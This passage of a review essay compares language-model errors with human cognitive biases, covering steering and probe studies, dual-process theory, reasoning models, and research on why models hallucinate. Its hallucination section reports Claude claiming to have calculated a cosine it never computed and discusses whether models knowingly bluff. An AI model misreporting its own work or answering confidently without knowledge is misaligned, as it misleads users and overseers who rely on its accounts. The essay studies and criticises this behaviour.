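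The researchers first trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from a model's activity whether a prompt contained only something that triggers a bias or also an instruction to be objective. The probe was right more than 99% of the time, but it was detecting the instruction. The researchers then wrote pairs of prompts that both described a mental shortcut, one encouraging the model to use it and the other discouraging it. New probes averaged 97.8% accuracy on these pairs.

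The researchers conclude that the model represents biases in a form that a simple classifier can detect. But the two prompts still contained opposite advice, so the classifier could succeed by detecting that advice, whether or not the model's answer was biased.

Changing the activity is a better test. The researchers took the average difference in activity between the two kinds of prompt, *v*, and subtracted a multiple of it while the model was answering:

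new activity = old activity − α × v

With the best settings, steering reduced the bias score by 26–32%. A 28% reduction, for example, would lower the score from its baseline of 0.50 to 0.36. Llama's average score on 25 other tests fell by less than one percentage point. Qwen's fell by 19.0 points when the researchers steered it away from judgement biases and by 10.8 points when they steered it away from the effects of how information appears, but it fell little for the other two groups.

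As a control, the researchers also subtracted a random direction. This reduced bias too, and the learned directions did only 1.6% better. Directions learned from one group of biases worked about as well on the others. Almost any disturbance of the right size may disrupt a biased pattern of answers, along with some useful abilities in Qwen's case. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that the researchers found the mechanism behind any particular bias.

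Huang and colleagues warn against reading human psychology into their results. They write that these patterns come from statistical correlations in training data and differ fundamentally in mechanism from human heuristics, which were shaped by evolution and limited resources. Their experiments didn't test this claim because they included no human measurements. A probe trained on one model scored 49.7% on the other, no better than guessing. This shows how hard it is to compare processes even between two language models, but it doesn't prove that the two work differently, since each network develops its own internal code.

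### Fast and slow thinking

The division between fast and slow thinking that Kahneman made famous is a version of dual-process theory, and psychologists often call the two kinds System 1 and System 2. In a common version, the fast kind proposes an answer and the slow kind sometimes checks it. The usual example is a bat and a ball that together cost $1.10, where the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people think first of 10 cents for the ball. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. If the ball costs *x* dollars,

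x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10

so x = 0.05, or 5 cents. Psychologists use this problem in the cognitive reflection test, a set of questions with tempting wrong answers.

Some critics doubt that there are two kinds of thinking. Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer argued in 2011 that intuitive and deliberate judgements can follow the same rules, so a fast answer need not come from a different system. Others question whether slow thinking corrects fast thinking. Bence Bago and Wim De Neys had people answer the bat-and-ball problem quickly while remembering something else, then answer again with no time limit. Many of those who gave the right answer the second time had also given it the first time.

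Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, gave cognitive reflection problems to successive OpenAI models. As with the Moses illusion, intuitive errors became more common as the models grew and then rarer, and the ChatGPT models mostly answered correctly. A review by Tang and Kejriwal (2024), *Humanlike Cognitive Patterns as Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models*, includes another study in which GPT-4 avoided the intuitive errors on variants of the cognitive reflection test, while older models made them.

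The ChatGPT models often wrote out their reasoning, which looks like slow thinking, but they remained accurate when Hagendorff and colleagues prevented this. These models, all from 2023 or earlier, must therefore have improved partly because their immediate answers were better. They may have learned to handle such problems or memorised the solution to a famous puzzle.

### Are reasoning models less biased?

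If longer reasoning works like slow thinking, reasoning models should be less prone to the classic biases. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested this with 30 short scenarios covering six biases, including anchoring, framing and loss aversion. It paired reasoning models from four families with similar models that don't reason, and allowed up to 8,192 tokens of thinking.

The reasoning models were slightly more biased in every family, although the overall difference could be due to chance. Anchoring was the only bias in the same direction as in people, and more thinking did not reliably reduce it. A one-line instruction to restate the anchor before answering reduced it on all five anchoring questions, but with so few questions this result falls just short of statistical significance. The token limits are also only maximums, so a model allowed 8,192 tokens can stop after a few hundred.

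Anchoring can persist despite effort in people as well as in models. In Tversky and Kahneman's original research, paying people for accuracy did not reduce it. This is a problem for the simple idea that effort removes bias.

Some studies found little bias for longer reasoning to correct. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) found no reliable shift in the decisions of o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 when a case came with an emotional story. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* (2026) compared ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with people in English, Hebrew and Russian. The models mostly did better than people on a test of confirmation bias, but still showed signs of the availability heuristic when judging how common words are.

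Reasoning can also make a model respond more to some influences. For *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) had 3,600 AI agents buy groceries in a simulated online shop. The agents ran on six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In each category they chose between two products, one of which was sometimes already selected or labelled as having the highest customer satisfaction. These are the estimated chances of choosing the promoted product:

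| | No reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Neither product promoted | 50% | 49% |
| Already selected | 92% | 86% |
| Highest customer satisfaction | 96% | 98% |

Halimeh and colleagues expected this from dual-process theory. People accept a preselected option without thinking, so thinking should weaken its effect, whereas a satisfaction rating only affects shoppers who think about it. But the second result is hardly a bias. If two packets of pasta seem equally good, it is sensible to choose the one that satisfied more customers, and a model that reasons well should do so more often.

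The researchers compare only behaviour and don't claim that the agents have two systems. They point out that the agents produced the pattern without the mental architecture or limited resources that the theory assumes. That makes the same pattern weaker evidence for two systems in any other decision-maker, including people.

### Making the model state the goal

A prompt can make even a non-reasoning model write out steps. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Heejin Jo gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car wash question 20 times with each of six prompts. Some prompts used STAR, a job interview format, and told the model to describe the situation, task, action and result in that order.

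| Prompt | Answered "drive" |
|---|---|
| Question only | 0% |
| Expert role | 0% |
| Expert role and facts about the user and car | 30% |
| Expert role and STAR | 85% |
| Expert role, STAR and facts | 95% |
| All of these and further background | 100% |

The facts included where the car was parked, but the model usually failed to use them. STAR gave it no new information. With the role and STAR alone, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 correct answers, and as getting the person there in the three wrong ones. Once the model has written that the car has to get there, "drive" is a much more likely continuation.

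These scores count only "drive" answers, and paired questions have shown that an apparent fix can make a model apply a requirement where there is none. The format's success was also fragile. The newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 100% with the short prompt, but between 0% and 30% with the one in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, which had more than 60 lines and came from an interview-coaching product.

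Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to answer before it reasons. In a separate trial, the model began with "Short answer: Walk", then went through the four steps, identified that the car had to be there and recommended driving.

This explanation fits that trial better than the main results. If the model had usually reasoned correctly after answering, most of its responses should have mentioned that the car had to be there, but only 7 of the 40 responses to the long prompt did. The long prompt also asked for 30 to 60 words in most answers, which left little room for four steps. The model may therefore have skipped the reasoning instead of doing it too late.

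In the first study, Jo also reports that wrong answers were harder to correct when the model had reached them through STAR, and calls the mechanism "token-level, not psychological". The evidence is thin, because there were only four such answers and the model corrected two of them when challenged. The contrast between token-level and psychological mechanisms is also doubtful, because people can become more committed to a view after arguing for it, and we can describe that psychologically even though neurons produce it.

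### More computation or human-like deliberation?

Almost any system that solves problems in steps will do better if it can take more steps, so improvement from longer reasoning is by itself weak evidence of a human-like process. Dual-process theory predicts more specifically that extra thinking should help especially when a tempting answer is wrong.

The results so far don't fit that prediction well. In a preliminary test by Halimeh and colleagues, reasoning raised accuracy at counting letters from 80.3% to 99.3%, with most of the gain on made-up words whose letter counts the models could not have memorised. Counting letters mainly requires enough steps. On the classic biases, where an irrelevant cue skews the answer, more reasoning made little difference.

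Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) give better evidence of something like deliberation in *The First Impression Problem*. They made each reasoning model answer every question immediately, 64 times, to find out what it would guess, and then let it reason normally. On one set of letter-counting questions, DeepSeek-R1's immediate guesses were right 55.8% of the time and its reasoned answers 99.2%.

The guess also seemed to affect the reasoning that followed. When the guesses were further from the final answer, the models wrote 21% to 43% more in the main tests. They took about as long to reach a first answer either way, so the extra length was probably not due to harder questions. Most of the extra text came after the first answer, when the models kept checking it.

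Dang and colleagues deleted the question as soon as a smaller reasoning model had reached its first answer. This cut the remaining reasoning by 31% to 53% and had little effect on accuracy. The model checked more after being trained to make wrong first guesses and less after being trained to make right ones.

This resembles the conflict between intuition and calculation that dual-process theory describes. A simple account in which more computation gives better answers doesn't predict it. But the models made poor use of the conflict, since much of their checking was redundant. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) similarly describes the model as "System 1.5", because its reasoning is slow but it has trouble monitoring its own progress.

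Bago and De Neys's method could provide the human data missing from this comparison. People could give a quick answer to the same questions, then work them out on paper, which would show how long they keep checking after they first reach an answer. If they also check for longer when that answer differs from their quick guess, people and models would share a feature of the reasoning process as well as the answers, though very different mechanisms could still produce the guesses.

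## Are hallucinations a form of cognitive bias?

Under Premise 5, hallucinations belong to the same family as the riddle and car wash errors. They look quite different at first, because more than a quarter of the people in Opper's test would have walked to the car wash, but very few people would make up a book when asked for a source.

### Which false statements count

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes asking DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and telling it to answer only if it knew. On three tries it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in the autumn. The researchers also asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT gave "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" (Carnegie Mellon, 2002), while DeepSeek and Llama gave other titles,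 from Harvard in 2005 and MIT in 2007. All three titles and years were wrong.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines a hallucination as a confident answer that isn't true. This includes a wrong birthday, a false citation, and a popular myth that a model repeats from its training text. *Innovation* (2026) uses a mathematical definition that doesn't depend on truth. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even if it correctly guesses someone's birthday. It doesn't hallucinate when it repeats one of Wikipedia's mistakes.

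*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* focuses on answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random draw of tokens. The birthday is a clear example, because the model gave a different date each time. We can't tell whether the citation is arbitrary, because Kalai and colleagues quote only one answer from each chatbot.

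Arbitrary answers fit poorly with premise 5, because a date that changes with every sample looks more like noise than systematic error. But the model keeps giving some date. So if there is a bias here, it is a tendency to answer without knowing, and we learn little from the particular date.

### Facts with no pattern

Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining would cause hallucinations even if every sentence in the training text were true. Spelling follows patterns, so a model can learn to spell words it has rarely seen, but birthdays follow no pattern, so it can't infer one person's birthday from other people's, however many it has seen.

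To estimate how many facts a model has never seen, they use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a collection of text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions are the only one for that person. With so many people turning up just once, there are probably many others whom the collection narrowly missed. Turing's estimate is that about 200 in 1,000, or 20%, of any further mentions would be of birthdays that the collection does not contain. A model that imitates the text closely will produce statements about such people equally often, and nearly all of them will be wrong, because 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. This gives a floor:

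hallucination rate ≳ share of training facts that appear exactly once

Counting the facts that appear once is a way to estimate how many the model never saw. The model may still get the facts it saw once right. The full theorem subtracts corrections that shrink as the training set grows. With 100 million training examples, they would lower the floor from 20% to about 18%.

The floor is a special case of a more general result. We can turn any language model into a judge of whether statements are valid by checking whether it gives each one a probability above some threshold. Suppose we test this judge on an equal mix of true statements and random false ones. Kalai and colleagues prove that, roughly,

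share of generated statements that are wrong ≥ 2 × share of test statements misjudged

The factor of 2 arises because half of the test statements are true and half are false. A model that misjudges 10% of the statements will therefore be wrong in at least about 20% of what it generates.

Both results assume that the model is calibrated, which roughly means that its probabilities match how often things turn out to be true. Pretraining tends to produce calibrated models, but a finished chatbot need not stay calibrated, so the theory does not show that hallucinations are inevitable. A program that answers "I don't know" to everything never hallucinates, and neither does one that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator and declines everything else.

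It also explains the birthday example better than the citation example. In a later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out that publications usually appear many times, on personal web pages, in CVs and in other people's references. Few should appear only once, yet models are notorious for inventing publications. They suggest that neural networks may store titles less reliably than a database does.

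None of this describes a heuristic. Someone who has never come across Kalai's birthday doesn't know it either, and we would not call their ignorance a bias. Unlike the model, though, most people would say they don't know.

### Why guessing pays

Post-training could teach models to say "I don't know", and it partly does. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed give no credit for that answer. On such a test, guessing a birthday at random earns 1/365 of a point on average, while leaving it blank earns nothing. Developers choose training data and methods partly by these scores, so they end up favouring models that guess.

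The proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the question and take off points for mistakes. A correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). If the model has a probability *p* of being right,

expected score of answering = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is above zero only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model with 50% confidence has an expected score of 0.5 − 0.5 × 3 = −1, so it should decline to answer and score 0. With 90% confidence, the expected score is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, so it should answer. A random guess at a birthday would lose nearly 3 points on average.

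As in the snake example, the best policy depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is, and when a wrong answer carries no penalty, it makes sense to answer almost any question. If the tests have shaped the models in this way, guessing suits the environment in which developers selected them but causes trouble when people rely on the answers. Hallucinations and human biases would then have a similar cause, although only at a very general level. Kalai and colleagues have not directly shown that the tests had this effect. To do so, they would need to train similar models under different scoring rules and compare how often the models guess.

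They did test how scoring affects the appeal of a simple remedy. Four models each answered the 4,326 factual questions in a benchmark called SimpleQA. In a second condition, each model answered every question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and declined if they did not. These percentages follow from the published scores:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, with the check | Wrong, with the check |
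|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers for three of the models and a third for Claude. Many of the errors were therefore arbitrary enough to change on a second try. The check also removed some of each model's right answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Claude had the lowest accuracy in the first condition, but it gave fewer wrong answers than GPT-5 or Grok 4 because it declined a third of the questions.

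A newer model, GPT-5.5, showed the same tendency in April 2026. Live in the Future reports that it got 57% of the questions right on the knowledge benchmark AA-Omniscience, a record at the time, but had a hallucination rate of nearly nine in ten. That rate covers only the questions it did not get right, so the model gave a false answer to somewhat less than 39% of all the questions.

These numbers are much higher than a user would see in ordinary conversation, because the benchmarks test knowledge of obscure facts. One SimpleQA question, for example, is about the years a Mexican politician was vice president. Hallucination rates have also dropped substantially since the early chatbots. The figures above predate Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, which may do better.

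### When a common fact displaces a rare one

Models also misstate facts that were in their training text. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes how a model can join parts of several true statements into a false one. If a question has two conditions and one is much more common in the training text, the model may respond only to that one. When the researchers asked a model for a famous singer in North Korea, it named Kim Jong Un because "North Korea" had overshadowed "singer".

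In a follow-up, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, trained models from scratch on made-up sequences of tokens, so that they knew exactly how often each "fact" appeared. Pairs of facts shared most of their wording and differed in a few tokens that determined the right answer. One fact in each pair was between 2 and 100 times as common as the other. The researchers measured

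R = how often the model gives the common answer to the rare question / how often it gives the common answer to the common question

If a model gives the common answer to 90% of common questions and 45% of rare ones, R is 0.5. R rose linearly with the logarithm of the ratio between the common fact's frequency and the rare fact's. Raising that ratio from 2:1 to 10:1 therefore increases R about as much as raising it from 10:1 to 50:1. R also rose when the distinguishing words made up a smaller part of the question.

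Larger models did worse. Zhang and colleagues think this is because these models compress their training text more efficiently and absorb rare exceptions into the general pattern. If so, a shortage of capacity does not cause this kind of error, contrary to explanations based on limited resources. The largest model tested had only 13 billion parameters, so the trend may not hold for today's larger models.

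One of their tasks shows how close this is to template matching. The model has to complete "Actions speak louder than" with "thoughts", but it may write the usual "words" instead. This is the same mistake as giving the stock answer to an altered riddle. It is the best support for premise 5, because here a hallucination and a reasoning error seem to have the same source.

But overshadowing doesn't explain every hallucination. It predicts a particular wrong answer, such as the most famous person in North Korea. For Adam Kalai's birthday, the model might be expected to repeat the birthday of a better-known Adam, but it gave three unrelated dates. Overshadowing is a more plausible explanation for the invented dissertations, since their titles combine common phrases from computer science and two of the three universities were wrong but famous. Nobody has checked whether it caused them.

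When a model names Kim Jong Un as a singer, the error resembles availability because the model retrieves the most accessible fact. But availability in Tversky and Kahneman's sense also includes the inference people draw from what they retrieve, such as how common something is, and the model isn't making that judgment.

### Recognising a name

Some hallucinations seem to begin when a model wrongly treats a familiar name as a subject it has information about. Anthropic found that Claude declines to answer questions by default, because a group of normally active components leads it to say that it has too little information. When a question mentions someone well known, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, a "known entity" signal suppresses this default and the model answers. The model declined to answer when asked about a made-up person called Michael Batkin, but when the researchers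 artificially activated the "known entity" signal, it answered that Batkin plays chess.

The signal can also misfire without any interference. If the model recognises a name but has learned nothing else about the person, the signal may still suppress the refusal, and the model then gives a plausible answer.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found similar signals in other models, for subjects including athletes and films. They identified the signals in a base model, which had only been through pretraining, and showed that changing them affected whether the chat version refused to answer. This suggests that models learn to recognise names during pretraining, and that later training teaches them to use this ability when deciding whether to decline.

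This mechanism resembles a heuristic more than any other in this section. Take-the-best also starts with recognition. Recognising a name is a good clue to whether a model can answer, since text that mentions a name often usually includes facts about the person. The clue should fail for people whose names are common in the training text but whose details are rare. Adam Kalai may be such a person, since his name is on many papers but his birthday appears in very few places, although nobody has traced what happened inside DeepSeek-V3.

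Two differences remain. Recognition helps a person choose between cities, whereas it affects whether the model answers at all. It is also unclear whether the model saves computation by relying on recognition, because declining to answer takes about as much computation as inventing a date.

### Overconfidence

If we define a model's behaviour as a cognitive bias whenever it would be one in a person, hallucinations qualify fairly easily. A person who gave three different birthdays after being told to answer only if they knew would be badly overconfident. So would someone who supplied a dissertation title, a university and a year without having seen any of them.

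Kalai and colleagues tested whether the models were overconfident or were only treating every question as an exam, where guessing is the right policy, by putting the scoring rule in the question. The models declined more often as the stakes rose, so they took some account of the rule. But when the rule was equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9 points for a wrong answer, all four models scored below zero without the consistency check, so they would have done better by declining every question.

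This result is good evidence of a bias in answering, because the standard of correctness is explicit and the models depart from it in a consistent direction. People are often overconfident too, but no people took the test, so we don't know whether they would score below zero on the same questions with the same penalties.

### The student's guess

Scott Alexander, in an essay on Astral Codex Ten, objects to the word "hallucination" because it makes models seem crazy. He compares them with a student who doesn't know the answer. On a multiple-choice test, most students guess. Asked who negotiated a purchase of land from Mexico, a student could write "John Smith", which has perhaps a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right and carries no penalty. Hardly any students do this, or invent a whole essay on the cotton gin with a fake historian as its source, because it would be embarrassing. Alexander argues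 that training rewards models for correct guesses and doesn't punish wrong ones, and that models have no shame to hold them back.

The guessing explanation fits the birthday example well, except that the model was told to answer only if it knew. A guesser with no information would probably give different dates on different tries. The explanation fits the invented citation less well, because a made-up title has almost no chance of being right. Alexander answers that over trillions of tokens, even absurd guesses are occasionally correct.

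Pretraining does penalise bad guesses, because its penalty is −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the correct token. Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and, for simplicity, that it produces the date as a single token. If it gives each of the 365 dates an equal probability, its penalty is about 5.9 whichever date is correct. If it puts 90% on one date and spreads the rest evenly, its average penalty is about 8.2. Pretraining therefore favours spreading the probability evenly here. The false confidence appears when the program picks one date according to these probabilities and prints only the date. GPT-4's developers found that its probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards, which fits the idea that later training does more to encourage confident guessing.

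Alexander goes further and claims that the model knows it is bluffing, citing researchers' observation that features related to deception become active while a model hallucinates. The studies by Anthropic and by Ferrando and colleagues don't support this claim. When a name was familiar, Anthropic found a signal that wrongly marked the subject as known, which is closer to an honest mistake than to a lie. Models do carry some information about their own uncertainty, which researchers can use to predict which answers will be wrong, but this doesn't show an intention to deceive. An active "deception" feature wouldn't show one either, because it might also respond to fiction or role play. A better test would be to suppress the feature and see whether the model starts admitting that it doesn't know.

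### Confabulation

Some patients with severe memory loss, for example from Korsakoff's syndrome, describe events that never happened. They usually believe what they are saying, so they are not lying. Neuropsychologists call this confabulation. In *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) recommend using the word for language models too. They argue that a hallucination is a perception of something that isn't there, and that a model perceives nothing. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has also said he prefers "confabulation".

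de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, agree, but would keep "hallucination" for speech recognition software, which sometimes writes down words that nobody spoke, especially during silences. They find several parallels between chatbots and patients. Both fill gaps with material that is plausible in context, and both are easy to lead. Asking a model to explain why vaccines cause autism invites a false answer, much as asking witnesses how fast two cars were going when they "smashed" can lead them to remember broken glass.

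De Boer and colleagues regard language model hallucination and human confabulation as similar in behaviour but fundamentally different in mechanism. People remember an event using stored traces of it and a process that checks whether the memory is plausible and when the event happened. Confabulation results when that process breaks down. A language model has no memories of events in this sense. They also exclude from the comparison errors that a model has copied from its training text, since copying an error is not filling a gap.

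The birthday example fits confabulation about as well as it fits the student's guess. The main difference between the two is whether the speaker notices the gap in their knowledge, and we can't tell that from the answer alone. A misfiring recognition signal points towards confabulation, because the model's own check has failed. A model that shows signs of uncertainty and answers anyway is more like the student. Different hallucinations may well need different descriptions, even when they look identical.

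Not every overlooked detail counts as confabulation. De Boer and colleagues give the Moses illusion as an example, in which people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark answer "two". But these people usually know that it was Noah, so they have no gap in their memory to fill.

### Indifference to truth

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished lying from bullshitting. A liar cares what the truth is, in order to hide it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argue that chatbot output is bullshit in this sense, because chatbots are designed to produce text that sounds human, not text that is true.

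Anthropic uses Frankfurt's term "bullshitting" for one specific case, in which Claude was asked for the cosine of a large number that it couldn't easily work out. Claude sometimes gave an answer and claimed to have calculated it, but the researchers found no trace of the calculation inside the model. The invented citation is similar, since its university and year were added only because citations usually have them.

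Indifference to truth is too broad to work as a general account of hallucination. It applies to true answers as well as false ones, so we can't use it to predict when a model will go wrong. It also fits pretraining, which rewards likely text whether or not it is true, better than it fits a finished chatbot. Claude declined to answer about Michael Batkin, and the models in Kalai and colleagues' test declined more often when wrong answers were penalized more heavily. These responses depend, at least imperfectly, on whether the answer is likely to be true.

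### Three objections to the human comparison

Gary Marcus, in *Humans versus Machines*, rejects the whole comparison. He argues that people say false things because they lie, misremember, fail to think, take drugs or suffer from mental disorders, whereas a language model produces true and false statements by the same process, predicting likely words without ever checking facts.

Heuristics also produce both truths and errors by a single process, so this is not a good reason to reject the comparison. Someone who judges distance by sharpness uses the same clue on a clear day and in haze. Marcus's point about checking is stronger, but it now needs qualification. Reasoning models spend much of their text rechecking first answers, and the consistency check removed many errors. But a model that compares two of its own answers does not check either against the world, and Gemini 3 Pro was still wrong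 on 9% of questions after the check. Marcus wants systems that store facts as facts, and Kalai and colleagues' remark about databases of titles supports this, at least for citations.

Another objection is that a model has no past to misremember. This is a strong objection to the term "confabulation", because patients who confabulate usually do so about their own lives. It matters less for the birthday or the citation, because a person who gets a stranger's birthday wrong isn't misremembering an experience either. Like the model, they have either lost the fact or never had it.

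The hardest objection to answer is that people are much less willing than models to invent details. Kalai and colleagues reply that exams reward bluffing in people too, but that people learn to admit ignorance outside school, where making up a birthday soon leads to embarrassment. On this view, people and models respond to penalties in the same way and have faced different ones. However, the models still answered too often after they were told the penalty, and Alexander's students would not write "John Smith" even when wrong answers carried no penalty, so the difference in behaviour is large, whatever its cause.

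People make things up freely when they don't notice they are doing it. Nisbett and Wilson's participants gave confident but mistaken explanations of their own behaviour, without having to overcome any shame. So people's reluctance to make things up helps prevent deliberate bluffing but does little when they don't notice a gap in their knowledge. If most hallucinations occur because a model wrongly recognises something as familiar, models and people differ less than the invented citation suggests.

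### False memories in people and models

Psychologists can produce false memories with a word list. People study words such as "rest", "doze", "slumber", "bed" and "dream", and later say which words were on the list. Many remember "sleep", which was not on it. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) gave such lists to models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. In the earlier study that supplied the lists, people falsely recognised the missing word 70% of the time, but the larger models did not show this effect.

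*Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) reached the opposite conclusion, that several leading models are prone to the same false memories as people. The two studies may disagree because they used different models or presented the lists differently. Either way, a person has to remember the list, whereas a model can usually still process it in the prompt. A list in the prompt therefore doesn't test what a model has kept from training, which is where hallucinated birthdays and citations come from.

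Similarities between language models and people could also come from the human-written text that the models are trained on. *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models* (2023) gave GPT-J, an early open model, lists of 20 facts and found several features of human memory in its recall. GPT-J has no separate memory system that would explain these features, and the researchers argue that it learned them from the statistics of its training text.

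Another result in *Analyzing Memory Effects* is closer to the invented citation. In a classic experiment on what psychologists call the fan effect, people learn sentences that pair a person with a place, such as "the lawyer is in the park". The more places they learn for the lawyer, the harder they find it to reject a false sentence that pairs the lawyer with a place from another sentence. The models recognised nearly all the sentences they had been given, but they also accepted more false pairings as the number of facts about each person or place grew. Both people and models make these errors, which, like the singer from North Korea, combine real pieces wrongly.
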